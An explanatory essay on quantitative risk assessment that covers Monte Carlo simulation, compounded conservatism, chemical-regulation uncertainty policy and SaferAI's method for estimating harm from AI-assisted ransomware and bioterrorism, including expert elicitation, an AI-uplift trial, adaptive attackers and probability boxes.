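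For a simple product of lognormal inputs, the formula for a stack's percentile gives the same answers without a simulation. Assessors need the simulation for cases the formula doesn't cover, such as an attacker who chooses between routes or a probability that can't exceed 1. With 10,000 rounds, the simulated 95th percentile in this example would typically be off by about 4 percent and the mean by about 8 percent. The mean's error is larger because a few enormous losses account for much of the mean. A million rounds would cut both errors to a tenth of their size but wouldn't correct a wrong input.

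These results describe uncertainty about the long-run average, not how losses vary from year to year. At the median inputs, an attack succeeds about once a century and typically causes $10 million in damage, so nearly every year has no loss. A developer who wants to know the chance of losing more than $50 million next year has to add a step to each round, in which the computer randomly draws the number of successful attacks and the damage from each.

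The simulation also helps the developer choose what to study next. Damage accounts for 53 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the loss, and the other two inputs for about 24 percent each. If research established that damage was exactly $10 million, the 95th percentile would fall from $3.0 million to $1.0 million. Establishing that the chance of success was exactly 1 percent would lower it only to $1.9 million.

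### How chemical regulators adopted distributions

Burmaster and Harris used simulations like this to criticize Superfund assessments, and EPA formally accepted the method a few years later. Its *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) allowed Monte Carlo simulation where assessors had adequate data and credible assumptions. EPA also asked them to report single-value estimates where possible, so that readers could compare the two. For human health, however, the policy covered only exposure, such as how much water people drink, and not the potency of a carcinogen, which was often the largest uncertainty.

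The 100-fold safety factor for other chemicals is the product of two factors of 10, so an assessor can treat it the same way and give each factor a distribution. Martin and colleagues calculated that 15 to 20 percent of chemicals need a factor above 100 when safe doses are based on rat studies. If that is right, and the two factors are independent, lognormal and equally variable, each 10 is at only about the 72nd to 77th percentile of its distribution. If each 10 were at the 95th percentile, only about 1 percent of chemicals would need a factor above 100.

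The shape of a distribution can matter as much as the data. In 1993, Renwick chose a factor of 4 to cover differences in how people absorb and remove a chemical. He had data on seven substances, and for five of them the standard deviation was no more than 80 percent of the mean. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 percent, the 99th percentile is 2.9 times the mean. But a bell curve that wide gives about one person in ten a negative value, which is impossible. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has no negative values and puts the 99th percentile at 4 times the mean. The 99.9th percentile is 3.5 times the mean on the bell curve and nearly 7 times on the lognormal.

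Regulators who use distributions must also decide how much protection they want. The traditional definition of a safe daily dose is one "without appreciable risk", and Martin and colleagues point out that nobody has given "appreciable" a legally binding number. Hattis and colleagues had proposed, as a "straw man", that regulators should be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 person in 100,000 would suffer a minimal harmful effect at the safe dose. The World Health Organization adopted a more general version of this in its 2014 guidance on uncertainty. The assessor states the size of the effect, the share of people who may suffer it and the desired level of confidence, then calculates the dose that meets all three.

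In *Beyond the RfD* (2018), Chiu and colleagues applied the WHO's method to more than 1,400 existing limits for 608 chemicals to find out how cautious they were. Most limits were within a factor of ten of the dose at which one could be confident that no more than 1 percent of people would be affected. For people exposed at the limit, the upper bound on the share affected was often several percent. Some of those effects were only small changes in a blood test, but the results don't fit the common belief that these limits are extreme worst cases.

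The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, went further than EPA by requiring some uncertainty analysis in all its scientific assessments. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains that officials mainly need to know the range of possible answers and how likely each is. EFSA doesn't require a simulation every time, because some of its advice is due within days. Assessors may keep using conservative assumptions, but should work out how much of the uncertainty those assumptions cover. They should also quantify the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can, and list the rest alongside the result.

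### SaferAI's method for AI misuse

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, published a method for AI in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage.
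3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose something measurable that indicates what an AI system can do, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given level of ability.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step is the hardest. Experts might have to imagine a system that can solve a particular hacking puzzle but nothing harder, and estimate the chance that a criminal group using it could write a certain kind of malware. For each question, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again.

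The computer turns these answers into a distribution. It treats the best guess as the most likely value rather than the mean, because that is what people tend to report. For quantities such as costs, it uses a distribution with fixed ends and the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If recovering from an attack costs at least $0.3 million, most likely $0.65 million and at most $1.5 million, the mean cost is about $0.73 million. In practice, the computer sets the minimum and maximum so that the distribution fits the expert's stated confidence.

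*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who alters invoices to a state agency that steals missile designs. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates to cover just one scenario, in which attackers use ransomware to lock a small firm's files until it pays. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them. A human expert checked the model's answers for implausible estimates.

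### What the ransomware model found

Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline for the ransomware scenario, without AI, from police reports, industry surveys and similar sources. They assumed 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each a year, a 6.4 percent chance of success, and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which comes to $102 million a year. As a check, they scaled the groups' income up to all comparable criminals and got about $600 million in ransoms. An independent estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so the baseline is at least plausible.

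The next table gives the language model's estimates for attackers with the best AI available in October 2025. The last row is for a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group each year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
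| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million |
| Total recovery cost a year | $6.2 million | $77 million | $1.4 billion |
| Total harm a year, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Total harm with the hypothetical system | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Multiplying the 95th percentiles in the first four rows of this AI misuse estimate compounds their conservatism. It gives a yearly recovery cost of about $9.5 billion, nearly seven times the simulated 95th percentile. The 15 percent chance of success in that calculation already comes from a simulation of nine steps, such as getting into the network and copying its files. An assessor who also set each of those steps at its 95th percentile would put the chance of success at 51 percent and the yearly cost at about $32 billion, or 23 times the simulated 95th percentile.

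Multiplying the most likely values instead gives an estimate that is too low, about $30 million, which is less than half the most likely total in the simulation. The most likely value of a lopsided distribution is usually well below its mean, and multiplying several such values compounds the shortfall.

The estimate of total harm with October 2025 AI spans a 200-fold range, while the most likely figure only doubles with the much more capable hypothetical system. The model therefore tells us much more about how uncertain the harm is than about how much it would grow as AI improves. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

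The human experts' answers would have widened the range. The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times the model's, and their distribution was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. Only one of the nine scenarios has human estimates, so nobody knows whether the other eight would show a similar gap.

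In two scenarios of the simulation, AI available in October 2025 reduced the expected harm. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone lowers the mean. Overconfident estimates can therefore make a risk look smaller even when the best guess is no lower. In the worked simulation, reducing σ for damage from 1.5 to 1 would cut the expected loss from $0.84 million to $0.45 million, although the median damage would still be $10 million.

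Some worst-case assumptions also remain fixed rather than being given distributions. SaferAI assumes that every attacker in a scenario uses AI to the full and can get past the AI's safeguards, and that defenders don't improve in response. If, hypothetically, only 40 percent of attackers could get past the safeguards, that assumption alone would make the estimate of added harm two and a half times too high. Murray and colleagues suggest including a factor for access as safeguards improve. A reviewer should therefore list the fixed assumptions in a probabilistic assessment as carefully as in any other.

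### What a measured input offers

Researchers can sometimes replace an expert's guess with a measurement. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

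Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by up to about 10 percentage points or raising it by up to about 7. Hong and colleagues got a more useful estimate by pooling the separate tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

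An assessor can treat this multiplier as a lognormal input with a median of 1.4 and a σ of about 0.32, much narrower than any input in the worked simulation. If AI multiplied the chance of success in that simulation by this amount, the 95th percentile of yearly loss would rise from $3.0 million to $4.3 million. If the assessor had no measurement and assumed a tenfold increase to be safe, it would rise to $30 million.

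When an attack requires several tasks, the uncertainty depends on how much AI's effects on those tasks vary together. If it required three tasks and AI had exactly the same effect on each, the overall multiplier would be about 2.7, with an interval from 0.4 to 18. If the three effects varied independently, the interval would be about 0.9 to 8. The trial's estimate for a typical task doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

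The trial also didn't measure how much later models would help a novice. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored far above experts on a set of virology questions. Nor did the trial measure how much AI helps stronger attackers, who may have the practical skill to use advice that a novice can't. An assessor could shift the measured distribution upwards and widen it for a newer model or a more skilled attacker, but would have to judge how far to shift it.

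Someone also has to estimate how a result like this affects the risk of an attack. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who made such estimates for bioterrorism in 2025. For example, he considered how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. John Halstead and Righetti made similar estimates for computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from one machine to another.

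In an example with invented figures, one person with the relevant education attempts such an attack every 20 years, and half of those who succeed in making the virus cause an epidemic. A 10-point gain in ability then adds 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.25 percentage points, to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A 7-point gain, roughly the largest consistent with the trial's completion rates for novices using mid-2025 models, would add 0.175 points. A 50-point gain, assumed as a precaution, would add 1.25 points. The trial considerably narrows the range for the gain in ability, but the number of attempts is still a guess, and any error in it changes the result by the same proportion.

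### Sparse data and shared mistakes

The most common objection to simulating attacks is the lack of data. Criminals don't report their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues found that sources gave widely different values for the same statistic. But an assessor who uses single values must choose them from the same data, and choosing a 95th percentile requires some idea of the distribution anyway. A wide distribution at least shows how little is known. Where experts can't give even a rough range, EFSA's approach is to leave the uncertainty out of the calculation and state that the result depends on an assumption about it.

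Experts read the same reports and may make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to consult more of them. If nine experts' errors are equally large and independent, averaging their answers cuts the typical error to a third of one expert's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging only cuts it to about three quarters, and adding more experts could never bring it below 71 percent. Five invented experts played by one language model probably have even more of their errors in common, and Murray and colleagues did find that the invented experts' answers varied less than the human experts' answers.

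Some checks can catch individual mistakes. SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert for review, and he objected to all three. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Neither check would reveal an error that everyone shared. For example, Murray and colleagues expect that failing to bring out a model's full abilities in testing would lower the estimates in every scenario.

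The best remedy is to compare predictions with what happens. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before researchers run trials of AI assistance. They also say one of their ransomware models predicts that attacks will rise enough for security companies to notice once AI can solve nearly all the tasks in one benchmark. If the rise didn't appear, SaferAI would have to revise the model. But the cause of any change could be hard to identify, because AI systems and criminals' methods are both changing.

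### False precision

A simulation can make guesses look like measurements. SaferAI's table gives the 5th percentile of yearly ransomware harm as $8,803,585.3608, although the 95th percentile is about 200 times higher. The assessor should round that figure to $9 million and always print the range beside it.

A deeper worry is that officials will remember the most likely figure and forget the range, which rounding doesn't prevent. But using words instead of numbers can hide disagreement. Two people can agree that AI "significantly" helps ransomware groups when one means 10 percent more attacks and the other means ten times as many. Murray and colleagues hope that specific numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree, but this only works if assessors publish the inputs as well as the result.

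Precise ranges can also leave out the worst outcomes. SaferAI's cost distributions have fixed upper limits, and the experts estimated average damage rather than the damage from an exceptional attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the total too low when rare disasters cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those disasters separately. For biological weapons, where a single attack could account for nearly all the expected deaths, an assessment without that separate model would be of little use.

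### Dependence and attackers who adapt

SaferAI's method accounts for some kinds of dependence between inputs. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one, and each round of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so one person's high estimates stay together. But the method doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although an easier crime would probably attract more criminals. In the worked simulation, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of these two inputs would raise the mean loss from $0.84 million to $1.4 million and the 95th percentile from $3.0 million to $4.3 million. Assessors who don't know the correlation can run the simulation with several plausible values.

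An attacker's reaction to a safeguard is harder to include. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the department's model, which treated a biological attack as a long series of events, including the terrorists' choices, and gave each a probability. The committee objected that terrorists watch what defenders do and choose accordingly. It said nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had fixed it.

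An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 80 percent of attackers use route A, which works 30 percent of the time, and the rest use route B, which works 20 percent of the time. The overall success rate is 28 percent. If a developer blocks route A and the risk model keeps the attackers' choices fixed, the success rate appears to fall to 4 percent. But if everyone switches to route B, it falls only to 20 percent. The developer would expect the safeguard to prevent 86 percent of successful attacks, but it would prevent only 29 percent.

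The committee wanted the department to explicitly model terrorists as making decisions in pursuit of their own goals. For an AI developer, that would mean recalculating each attacker's best route after every proposed safeguard, instead of giving each route a fixed probability. The result would still be uncertain because it depends on assumptions about what attackers want and how much they know. A developer could run the simulation once with attackers who never switch routes and once with attackers who always find the best remaining route. The true risk would usually lie between the two results, unless an attacker discovered a route the developer hadn't thought of.

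### Bounds on probabilities

An assessor who can't justify an exact distribution can use a probability box, or p-box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each percentile. Benford and colleagues suggest calculating with such bounds to find out how much uncertainty a set of conservative assumptions covers.

In the worked simulation, suppose experts agree on the spreads but can say only that the median number of attempts lies between 0.5 and 2 a year, and that the median chance of success lies between 0.5 and 2 percent. Each median could then be half or double its original value, so the loss could be a quarter or four times as large:

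| Yearly loss | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.025 million | $0.4 million |
| 95th percentile | $0.74 million | $11.9 million |

If the developer's policy is to keep the 95th percentile below $20 million, it needs no further analysis, because even the upper limit is below that threshold. Stacking three 95th percentiles at the original medians would have produced a figure above it. If the threshold is $5 million instead, whether the developer meets it depends on where the medians lie, so the developer needs better evidence about attempts or success rates.

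A p-box can also allow for unknown dependence. Suppose the assessor knows the original distribution of each input but not how the three are related. If the assessor sets each input at a value that has a 1.67 percent chance of being too low, the total chance of an underestimate is at most 5 percent, however the inputs depend on one another. The resulting upper limit is about $172 million, compared with a 95th percentile of $3.0 million if the inputs are independent. The limit is valid but too high to help with most decisions. Even rough evidence about dependence could therefore help this developer more than a better estimate of any single input.

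The upper limit of a p-box can also contain compounded conservatism. The $11.9 million figure, for example, combines the highest median for attempts with the highest median for success. With more inputs, the limits can spread so far apart that nearly every decision threshold falls between them. The assessor should then ask experts which combinations of medians are plausible, and use exact distributions for the inputs that have good data.
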